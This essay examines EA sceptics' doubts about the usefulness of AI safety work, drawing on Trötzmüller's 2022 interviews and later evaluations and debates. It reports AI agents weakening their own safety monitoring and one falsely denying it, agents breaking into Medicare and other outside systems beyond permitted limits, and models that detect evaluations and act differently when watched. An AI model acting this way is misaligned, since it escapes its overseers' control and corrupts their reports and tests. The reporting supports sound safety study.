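# Doubts about the usefulness of AI safety work in Lukas Trötzmüller's 2022 interviews with effective altruists

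## The interviews and the way effective altruists compare causes

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Its members, who call themselves EAs, support work on problems as different as malaria, factory farming, pandemics and nuclear war. They compare whole problems to decide which should get the next dollar or worker, a practice they call cause prioritization. One of these problems is existential risk from artificial intelligence, the risk that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could become. AI safety work is the technical research, policy work and field-building (finding and training people for the other two) meant to reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

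Some effective altruists think the movement puts too much emphasis on AI safety. Lukas Trötzmüller interviewed 22 of them and set out their arguments in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022).

The danger discussed in the interviews comes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Trötzmüller did not define the term, and one reader complained in the comments that general intelligence seemed "an ill posed concept". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) later defined it as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, as measured by cognitive tests like those people take.

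Capabilities are what AI systems can do, and capabilities research enables them to do more. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, but people use the word loosely. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers behaviour, goals and values, with a note that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a conception on which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks users give it. Aligning a system in that sense means making it better at its tasks, which is hard to tell apart from capabilities research. So a person who doubts that alignment research helps may have quite different work in mind from a person who defends it.

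### Twenty-two sceptics

Over some months of casual conversation, Trötzmüller had noticed that many EAs doubted the importance of AI safety. He thought some of them argued well, while others relied on arguments already refuted in sources they hadn't seen. He hoped the interviews would help people explain AI safety better. He disclosed that he had studied the subject for about 150 hours and started out believing that AGI posed a substantial existential risk this century. He found only a few of the arguments convincing and did not meaningfully change his position.

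Trötzmüller chose and arranged the words of sceptics he disagreed with, but his method gave them some protection against misrepresentation. He aimed to understand people and raised counterarguments only when these helped them explain their positions. When he condensed a long answer, he asked the speaker to approve his version.

Trötzmüller screened people with two questions. He asked whether the development of general AI could plausibly lead to human extinction, excluding cases where bad actors deliberately use AI as a tool, and whether AI safety is overrated within EA as a cause area. He interviewed only those who answered no to the first question or yes to the second, so people could qualify even if they thought AI could plausibly cause extinction, as long as they considered the cause overrated.

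Trötzmüller recruited interviewees on Reddit's effective altruism forum, in two Slack channels (EA Groups and EA Germany) and in the Effective Altruism Facebook group. He asked readers whether they had heard of existential risk from advanced AI, and whether they thought the risk "small or negligible" and the safety concerns "overblown". He said he was looking for effective altruists who believed that AI safety "gets too much attention".

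The people who volunteered for interviews were mostly part-time EAs. Each week, 30% spent an hour or less on EA activities (including a high-impact career, reading, thinking and meeting other EAs), 35% spent two to five hours, 20% spent between five and twenty, and 15% spent more than twenty. In total, 10% had spent less than 10 hours on AI safety, 50% between 10 and 50, 25% between 100 and 150, and 15% had spent 150 or more. Most (55%) did not work professionally with AI or machine learning. It was a small part of the job for 20%, and the remaining 25% included AI developers, a data scientist and an AI entrepreneur.

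All these percentages are multiples of five. One person in 22 is about 4.5%, so most of the percentages cannot be exact shares of 22. Trötzmüller either rounded them or used fewer answers (twenty would fit every figure).

Most of the interviewees had some familiarity with the subject, but more than half had spent no more than 50 hours on it. Denise Melchin commented on the post that interviewing people with more exposure to the debate might have been a better way to find good arguments, though she saw a use in knowing where a mixed group of EAs stood. A weak argument in the post may therefore be a poor version of a better one, and refuting it may leave the better one unanswered.

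Part 1 of the post gathers reasons why existential risk from AGI seems implausible, such as that progress will be slow or that people could just switch the machine off. Part 2, the main subject here, gathers reasons why AI safety might be overrated within EA. The two parts overlap slightly. Trötzmüller put "Alignment is impossible" in Part 1, although it is a reason to doubt the usefulness of the research rather than the risk from AGI.

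Most of the text is direct quotations from the conversations, which Trötzmüller cleaned up slightly and rearranged as bullet points. He took the blame for any that had made more sense in the original interview. He did not count how often an argument came up, and he warned that the number of bullets under a heading doesn't indicate how many people held that view, because sometimes one interviewee supplied them all. He also left out general arguments about longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future matter most in doing good. The text would therefore include little from effective altruists who give AI safety low priority because they give future generations less weight.

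Another commenter, Vaidehi Agarwalla, asked whether the wording of the invitation had skewed the sample. She could imagine people who were very worried about alignment but did not think current approaches were tractable. Trötzmüller replied on 20 July 2022 that the sample was "biased in many ways". He attributed this to where he had recruited, time zones that made interviews impossible, and people who answered too late. He said he had interviewed some people like those Agarwalla described, and "quite a few" who worried about alignment but did not want it to get more resources. Many of the 22 had said yes to the first question.

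Agarwalla's suspicion still looks right. EAs who expect disaster and think the research is hopeless would have had little reason to answer an invitation addressed to people who find the risk small, so the post probably underrepresents their doubts. One reader with this view commented that the risk was high and that nothing less than a major cultural upheaval across the developed world would help.

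Trötzmüller had planned to publish statistics on the two screening questions but gave up because most people who discussed the second in detail "kept referring back to" the first. This makes it hard to treat the usefulness of safety work as a separate matter from the size of the risk. Someone who says safety is overrated may mean that the risk is small, and then the objection depends on whether that estimate of the risk is right.

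Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, provide numbers from the movement's own survey of about 3,000 EAs, who answered in November and December 2022, a few months after the interviews appeared. Global poverty and AI risk received the highest ratings, with biosecurity close behind. On average, highly engaged respondents rated AI risk above every other cause, while less engaged respondents rated it lower. About two-thirds of Trötzmüller's interviewees spent five hours a week or less on EA, so he may have drawn on the part of the movement where doubters are more common, though hours per week and self-described engagement are different measures.

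*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, reports that about 70% of some 1,850 respondents called AI risks a top or near-top priority, and 35% called them the top priority. However, neither survey measures how common the objections are, and a respondent could rate a cause near the top while thinking that it gets too much money.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

"Overrated" implies a standard of comparison, and EAs have a fairly definite one. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a formula in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers that do good, adopted his version. It has three factors:

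- Importance is how much good it would do to solve a problem entirely.
- Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already gets, and so how large a proportional increase one more unit makes.

EA Forum's *ITN framework* gives the definitions as ratios:

importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved

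tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources

neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiply the three and the middle terms cancel:

**importance × tractability × neglectedness = good done ÷ extra person or dollar**

The same result follows from calculus. Let I be the value of solving the whole problem, p(r) the share of it that total resources r would solve, and R the resources it gets today. One more unit of resources is worth I × p′(R). Multiplying and dividing by R gives I × [R × p′(R)] × [1/R], where the three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order.

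80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* assumes that returns normally diminish, most likely logarithmically, because people take the best opportunities first. If returns are logarithmic, the middle term stays the same however much the world already spends. If two problems differ only in their budgets, the next dollar then does a tenth as much good on the one with ten times the money.

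An invented example shows the effect of a low value. Suppose a disease will kill 100,000 people unless somebody solves it, so that solving each 1% of the problem saves 1,000 lives. The world spends $10 million on it. Adding 1% to that budget, or $100,000, solves 0.1% of the problem and saves 100 lives.

If the disease threatens only 1,000 people, the same $100,000 saves one life. It also saves only one life if the disease threatens 100,000 people but 1% more money solves just 0.001% of the problem, or if the world already spends $1 billion on the disease, so that the donation adds just 0.01% to the budget. Each of these changes alone makes the donation a hundred times less useful, however good the other two factors are.

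80,000 Hours prefers to ask what a doubling of resources would achieve. In the first version of the example, with logarithmic returns, a doubling would solve about 7% of the problem. This falls between the figures that *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gives as typical, which are 10–100% for a problem where progress is easy and 1% for one where it is slow. 80,000 Hours gives ageing as an example of a cause that may fail on tractability alone. Ageing accounts for almost two-thirds of the world's ill health and very few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists believe it is very hard to solve.

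Tractability can also be negative, if extra work makes a problem worse. The product is then negative too, and the more important the problem, the greater the harm. This is why the suspicion that safety work does harm is a more serious objection than the suspicion that it does nothing.

80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it, so a safety project that may well fail can still score higher than the alternatives. Individuals also have to consider personal fit, meaning how well their skills suit the problem. 80,000 Hours treats fit as a large bonus on top of the three factors, because the best people in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median.

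*Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* says that very few people do the calculation, and those who do can make serious mistakes. Lizka, a writer on the forum LessWrong, lists some in *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (BOTECs are back-of-the-envelope calculations), and two of them apply directly to AI safety. The first is to count the importance of the whole problem when an approach can address only part of it. She thinks that no amount of money for technical alignment research could bring the risk of rogue AI making the Earth uninhabitable down to about zero. The second is to define the problem broadly when estimating importance and narrowly when estimating neglectedness. Someone who includes every possible AI catastrophe in the problem, but counts only self-described safety researchers as working on it, will make the cause look better than it is.

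80,000 Hours also cautions that neglect is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons. A sceptic could argue that most of the world had a good reason to ignore AI risk in 2022.

The table sorts the interviewees' objections by the factor each would lower if it were right. Some fit only roughly, because the interviewees raised them in conversation and weren't organizing them by these factors.

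| Objection | Factor it attacks |
|---|---|
| Alignment is impossible | Tractability |
| Small institutes outside the big AI companies will find nothing important | Tractability |
| Nobody has given a clear theory of change, a step-by-step account of how the work would reduce the risk | Tractability, which might even be negative |
| Researchers do not explain their technical approaches clearly | Tractability |
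| Some projects have only a tenuous link to the risk | Tractability |
| A rogue researcher could get round any controls | Tractability |
| If the danger is real, a ban on AI development would make more sense | Tractability of research, compared with that of a ban |
| Able people are already at work, and current and expected resources will be enough | Neglectedness |
| AI safety already gets a large share of EA grants and needs a justification to match | Neglectedness |
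| EA pushes too many people into the field | Neglectedness and personal fit |
| The risk is too small, or the evidence for it too thin | Importance |
| The belief in AI risk owes too much to a few thinkers, to status and to self-interest | Importance, by way of trust in the estimates |
| AGI is a long way off | Importance of working on it now |
| Narrow AI, built for single tasks such as targeting adverts, gets overlooked | Importance, relative to AGI |
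| Other risks need resources too | All three, compared across causes |

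## Whether safety research can make progress

Trötzmüller heard the claim that alignment is impossible, which would make alignment research useless. He also heard that alignment is so easy that AI companies would manage it anyway, in which case the research would be close to useless.

Some interviewees thought alignment was easy and proposed a fitness function (the score that a system learns to maximise) that doesn't let the AI gather resources. They argued that an AI clever enough to stop people from switching it off would also notice that it had overstepped its core directive. They thought the usual disaster stories are about AI "designed without guardrails". Others thought alignment was impossible because human goals conflict and keep changing. They also doubted that people could impose their will on a system free to modify itself.

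Both positions now look too strong. Conflict between human goals is a serious problem for anyone who wants an AI to serve all of humanity, but a company can train a system to do what its user intends without resolving that conflict. Guardrails have proved less dependable than the optimists expected. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. The worry about self-modification is harder to answer, and it has become more pressing as AI does more of the work of building AI.

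If alignment is difficult but possible, research can matter. The interviewees had several reasons to doubt that the research people do is any good.

### No clear theory of change

One interviewee, who had worked in international development, hadn't seen a clear theory of change for AI safety work. The argument went roughly like this:

1. Nice-sounding ideas without empirical backing tend to fail (and often make the problem worse).
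2. AI safety work is such an idea, because there is no strong evidence that the risk is likely or that the work can reduce it.
3. EA shouldn't make such an idea a flagship cause.

The lesson about failure comes from a field where people can check results. A charity can hand out mosquito nets in some villages but not others and count the malaria cases. Nobody can run such a trial on human extinction, and a movement that insisted on one would also have to give up on preventing nuclear war. It is fairer to ask for evidence about each step by which the work is supposed to help.

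A high failure rate doesn't defeat the case for safety research, because 80,000 Hours' way of scoring problems allows for projects that are unlikely to succeed. This defence is a little too convenient, though, because it would justify any project with high enough stakes.

For some kinds of safety work the steps are easy to write down. Take outside testing of AI models:

- Testers get access to a model before it can do serious harm.
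- Their tests reveal dangerous behaviour if there is any.
- The company or a government responds, by fixing the model or holding it back.
- The fix still works outside the tests.
- Other companies with comparable models do the same.

If each step has a 70% chance of working, given that the earlier ones have worked, the whole chain works about 17% of the time. At 90% per step, it works 59% of the time. The figures are invented, but with a chain this long, evidence about any single step can change the estimate a lot. In 2022 the interviewee could fairly complain that there was very little such evidence. There is more now, mainly about whether testers get access, whether they find anything important and whether anyone can trust the tests.

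### Small institutes and access to the leading models

Another objection from the interviews concerns who does the research. Its premises are:

- Small groups inside organizations with plenty of computing power, money and data, such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Google, have driven most of the progress in both capabilities and alignment, and they have done it by experiment.
- Theoretical work at places like MIRI and FHI has contributed nothing meaningful to this progress, apart from popularizing alignment and making it normal to discuss.
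- Outsiders cannot examine and manipulate the leading models, which are the only ones with a real chance of becoming AGI.

MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, co-founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. FHI was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The conclusion was that EA money helps directly only if it influences the big companies, their future employees, or regulators.

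That would redirect money within AI safety without reducing the total. Influencing recruits and regulators is field-building and policy work, so a person could accept all the premises and still rank AI safety first. The exception for popularizing is also large. If MIRI and FHI persuaded able people to worry about alignment, and some of those people went to work at OpenAI or DeepMind, then the two institutes did what the objector wanted donors to pay for.

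A commenter called niplav replied on 19 July 2022 that people seemed to think AI safety research was "limited to MIRI & related organisations". The commenter wrote that this was wrong, but that the field's variety might be hard to see from outside.

Neither MIRI nor FHI is still a research institute of the kind the objector had in mind. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it was putting policy and communications ahead of research, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. FHI closed that April, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020. Its closure followed a conflict within the university, so it is poor evidence about the worth of FHI's research. MIRI came closer to conceding the objection when it moved to the sort of work the objector recommended, although it thought it lacked time rather than access.

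Other small groups have had more influence through their research. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the findings alarmed people in the field and that some called for new regulation.

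Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from the people in charge of it. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists work it has done with OpenAI. Together they stress-tested training meant to prevent scheming and showed that models behave differently when they are aware of tests and oversight. They also found that, as reinforcement learning (training by reward) goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over users' instructions.

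Both groups needed a company's cooperation, and such cooperation has grown over the years. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for independent tests of early model versions to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave outside testers access to their most capable internal models. The testers could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

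Apollo Research still thought the usual arrangements for external testing were inadequate. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. A dangerous model might do harm inside the company long before then, and much of the risk depends on how the company monitors its models and reacts to bad behaviour. Apollo's example was an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem had arisen much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

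On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team the kind of access its own employees have. The aim, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Six METR employees got company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results, but Anthropic can require it to redact sensitive ones.

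A month later, OpenAI also made agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff have six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

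This falls well short of what OpenAI had promised, although outsiders had much less in 2022. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and called the four groups good picks, but he also thought it fell short of Altman's pledge. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up.

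The objector was right that access was a bottleneck, and it still is. But the advice to donors doesn't follow from that. The companies could bring in METR and Apollo in 2026 only because those groups already existed and knew how to test models, which someone had to fund beforehand. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

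Donors can also keep evaluators from depending financially on the companies they evaluate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI researcher David Krueger said that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models, and that work without them seems less relevant. But some company employees reported having little more access than academics have.

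The objection still applies to theoretical work. METR and Apollo run experiments on the leading models, which is the kind of research the objector thought productive, so their success is not evidence that an institute can make progress on alignment by theory alone.

### Analogies and short stories

One interviewee complained about not understanding how safety research is supposed to work. Climate scientists can explain how people affect the atmosphere, the interviewee said, but in AI "everything I hear is by way of analogy", such as the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the world into them. The interviewee said "I don't want to read short stories by Eliezer Yudkowsky any more" and asked to see the actual technical problems, for instance as a set of equations. If the field hadn't got that far, the interviewee thought it should publicize that. For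 comparison, the interviewee noted that donors to GiveWell, which evaluates charities, can read its reports.

The irritation rests on the inference that researchers with a strong case would have published it by now, since EAs are technically literate and have asked for details for years. Because they haven't, they probably have no strong case. The weak point is the assumption that no strong case has been published, because the interviewee was judging only from the work that had reached them. In the comments, niplav listed more rigorous works that people recommend too rarely, including Ajeya Cotra's report on when advanced AI might arrive, Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and, to a lesser extent, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*.

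Those works address only half of the complaint, because they are mostly about why AI might be dangerous or how soon, and the interviewee had also asked how researchers propose to make it safe. *Human Compatible* does offer a solution, but another commenter, Oliver Sourbut, found its ending "overly optimistic". A third commenter, who had once been sceptical, wrote that Yudkowsky's pieces had failed to persuade because they didn't use concepts from machine learning.

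Trötzmüller attempted his own remedy in February 2023, when he and Vael Gates, who had interviewed 97 AI researchers, published an interactive guide to the arguments. Four of its five chapters deal with the danger, covering when generally capable AI will arrive, the alignment problem, the incentives an AI might have to seek things like power, and the ways it could do harm. Only the last, "Pursuing Safety Work", deals with the work itself. Each chapter opens with an argument, and readers who disagree pick their objection from a list, read a reply and record whether they find it plausible (the chapter on harms has no replies). Most of the objections come from Gates's AI researchers, not from the EAs who had doubted the usefulness of the work.

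Trötzmüller thought parts of the guide's argument could be more solid. He and his co-author also wondered whether readers who chose from a short list of options and then got a lot of text against their choice might become more set in their view, so that the guide would do more harm than good.

People have continued to make this complaint since the guide. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), published on the website of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote that they wanted to answer these critics but found "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that united the safety community. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which is friendlier to the field and draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, supports the complaint. It started from the observation that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's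 heads and in lunchtime conversations.

The ideas also haven't reached most people who build AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check. Only about 10% of the people Field wrote to replied, and if they were more interested in the subject than the rest, the true shares are higher. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with these concepts. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better, but people who aren't worried also have less reason to read about them.

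A field can make progress even if its researchers explain it badly, so the objection gives donors more reason to withhold trust than to think the problem is intractable. That may still be enough reason for a donor to choose a charity with a published evaluation over AI safety.

### Evidence of AI going wrong

Several interviewees quoted in the post wanted different kinds of evidence. One wanted concrete cases and asked, "Which AI things already went wrong?" Another said there was no factual evidence of AI killing people, certainly not in large numbers. A third would have been "a little bit more spooked" by a peer-reviewed paper with a preliminary model for an AGI.

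The request for cases was reasonable in 2022, and companies have since published some. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June one of the agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

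In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic put some of the blame on the models, judging that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they did.

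These cases are good evidence that capable agents will overstep limits to finish a task, and that their makers don't always prevent it. They are much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction. Australia's prime minister called the breach "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor, and Anthropic's models were doing the task they had been given, though too zealously and in the wrong place. These cases won't satisfy anyone who wants to see mass deaths before taking the risk seriously, but that evidence would come too late.

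The incidents happened at two companies that employ many safety researchers, so a sceptic can count them as failures of the research. But they also give researchers real misbehaviour to study, whereas in 2022 researchers had mostly thought experiments and small demonstrations.

### Test results as a measure of progress

If safety research works, models should misbehave less, and by one measure they do. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 went outside its permitted limits in 39% of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Such a large drop within one line of models is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can make progress.

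However, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may have become better behaved in general, or it may have become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Apollo's finding that models act differently when they are aware of a test makes the second explanation plausible but does not establish it, because the two figures come from different tests and a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic itself said that the model's suspicions make its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

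*AI safety seems hard to measure*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, calls a version of this the King Lear problem. Lear had to judge how his daughters would treat him after he gave up his power, but he could observe them only while he still had it. People can likewise watch how an AI behaves while they are in control, but they can't cleanly test how it would behave if it could take over. The essay adds that results from today's systems may not carry over to more capable ones, much as results from lab mice may not apply to humans.

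Field's survey of experts doesn't settle whether safety research can make progress. Only 17% of respondents agreed that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time", and industry professionals rejected the statement slightly more firmly than safety researchers did. But the statement is about delay and wasted time, and a person can reject both complaints while thinking that most of the research will fail. Field didn't ask which lines of research were likely to succeed.

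Better evidence would come from situations that a model has no reason to think are tests. Apollo plans to look for subversion by OpenAI's models during their use inside the company, and to check whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A falling rate of incidents in ordinary use would be even more convincing, provided that companies disclosed every incident and how much work their agents had done. A count alone, such as OpenAI's 19, could rise because more agents were at work or because the company was looking harder for incidents.

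## Whether safety work can do harm, and whether a ban would be better

None of the interviewees whom Trötzmüller quotes says outright that safety research speeds up AI. The interviewee who wanted a clear theory of change comes closest, warning that untested ideas "often tend to make the problem worse", but this interviewee was voicing a general suspicion and did not explain how safety work would cause harm.

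Others on the EA Forum had such an account. *Is working on AI safety as dangerous as ignoring it?* raises the worry that "working on AI safety" might just mean "working on AI". *When is AI safety research harmful?* works the idea out further. If we add the effect on investment, which later critics stress, the argument has three premises:

1. Safety methods make AI systems more useful.
2. Companies deploy useful systems sooner and investors put more money into them, so AGI arrives earlier.
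3. The world loses time to prepare, and this costs more than the methods gain.

The first premise is hard to deny. *When is AI safety research harmful?* distinguishes what a system can do from how well people can use it to get what they want. Safety research improves the second almost by definition. In the essay's example, nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, so a researcher who fixes that fault also makes the robot sellable. Some safety research may also require new abilities. An AI that learns people's values from examples, for instance, may need a very good model of human psychology.

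Whether the third premise holds depends on the size of each effect. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a research programme cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and that each year of lost preparation adds 0.5 points. The programme then reduces the net risk only if it brings AGI forward by less than two years. If it brings AGI forward by three years, it raises the net risk by half a point. A lost year adds less risk than this if nobody would have used it well, and probably more if it falls just before AGI, when researchers have the most relevant systems to study.

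Research could also do harm by making a company willing to take a risk it would otherwise refuse. Say a company will release an AGI only if the risk of catastrophe is below 5%. At 10%, the company holds the system back, so the system endangers nobody. If research lowers the risk to 4%, the company releases the system, and the danger goes from zero to 4%. *When is AI safety research harmful?* predicts that companies will accept more risk than they should, because they would bear only part of the harm from an extinction. But the argument holds only if everyone else holds back too. If a rival would have released the system at 10%, the same research cuts the risk by more than half.

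In the essay's worst case, alignment is very hard, the people in charge don't know it, and failure comes suddenly. Research then removes the small failures that would have warned them. If failures instead grow gradually with the remaining flaws, any research reduces the harm. The essay recommends continuing the research despite the uncertainty, because it is easier to stop a research programme than to start one. A commenter thought the opposite was often true, since people who get paid for something are reluctant to give it up. MIRI did make its research a lower priority, though it had no product to sell.

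The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, argues that no field of technical AI research, including alignment, is sure to help humanity. An AI that reliably obeys its user will also obey a user who wants help building a dangerous one. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, limits the criticism to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose methods can help their employers' products.

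### RLHF and ChatGPT

The best-documented case of safety work that may have done harm is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano and others worked on it at OpenAI as a step towards scalable oversight. In November 2022, four months after the interviews appeared, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used RLHF, and many billions of dollars of investment in AI followed.

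Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, gives alignment researchers a large share of the responsibility. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, includes himself in the criticism. He writes that self-described alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic first built larger language models and then applied RLHF to them. Some at OpenAI also worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, on the theory that looking things up would make a model more honest. A researcher from the team later described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

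Christiano has defended the work on RLHF, arguing in a passage that Ngo quotes that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead. Ngo responds with a result from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that used RLHF. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. It is hard to call RLHF unimportant if it can make up for a hundredfold difference in size.

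An objection from Beth Barnes makes the result less decisive. She argued that the small model was probably overfitted, meaning that it had learned the preferences of the particular raters who then judged it. Ngo at first replied that this didn't change his point much, but in the comments he granted that it could plausibly bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

It is also somewhat unclear which model the small model was compared with. Christiano's claim concerns models trained on good examples. Ngo says that the larger model had this kind of training, but the sentence he quotes from OpenAI mentions only "a 175B GPT-3 model". If that model had no such training, the result shows that training in following instructions matters a great deal, but not whether that training had to be RLHF.

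Ngo also cites Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who said of a similar project there, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which according to Ngo had no RLHF, gave "fairly unhinged" answers. So RLHF probably helped companies sell chatbots sooner, but nobody has shown how much sooner, and the break-even calculation depends on that. One commenter put the speed-up from the whole AI safety community at 24 to 48 months at the very most. On the invented figures above, that speed-up would add 1 to 2 percentage points of risk, and the community's work would have to have reduced risk by more than that to do net good.

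Christiano's other argument is that going faster early may be safer. If companies put off an easy improvement such as RLHF, people will underestimate AI for longer, and the change will be more abrupt when it comes. People in the field call this unused progress an overhang. A commenter made a similar argument about hardware, saying that if AGI arrives earlier, it will have fewer chips to run on, so progress through the dangerous stage will be slower and people will have more time to react.

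Ngo replies that safety people have used this reasoning to justify speeding up one input after another, until nothing remains to slow things down later. The hardware version also looks weaker if AI can rapidly improve its own software, as many in the field now expect, though defenders answer that having fewer chips would slow that too. The argument is coherent, but people can use it to justify almost any acceleration, and a company that profits from going faster has a financial incentive to believe it.

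In the most useful reply, Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote that the overhang arguments seemed "bad or half-baked in retrospect" and agreed that alignment research had made AI more commercially valuable. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and should change course if those choices had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had assumed, without showing it, that the benefits were close to nothing. Marks wrote that today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, that they write out reasoning people can monitor, and that they can help with work nobody can score automatically. He credited much of this to the choice of language models as the route to advanced AI.

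Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of them to luck. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he accuses people with money and prestige at stake of relying on guesses nobody could check about what would otherwise have happened, and their colleagues of being too timid to object. That is a good reason to distrust a researcher's own estimate of the benefits, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. When a commenter showed him that Yudkowsky, a frequent critic of such work, had praised a follow-up paper on RLHF at the time, Ngo said this moved him a little towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

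### Telling safety from capabilities

A donor who takes the objection seriously could fund only research that doesn't also make AI more capable. One way to identify such research is to check whether models' scores on a safety benchmark rise with their general ability. *Safetywashing* did this, and a co-author reported in the comments on Ngo's essay that about half the safety benchmarks they tested were highly correlated with general capabilities, including benchmarks for alignment with human preferences, the aim of RLHF. Another commenter asked for figures on models from 2025 and 2026, which would be more useful now.

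A high correlation shows that scores on the benchmark would probably have improved anyway, so safety researchers deserve little credit for the rise. It doesn't show that safety research speeds up AI. In cause prioritization terms, it suggests the work is less neglected but leaves open whether its tractability is negative.

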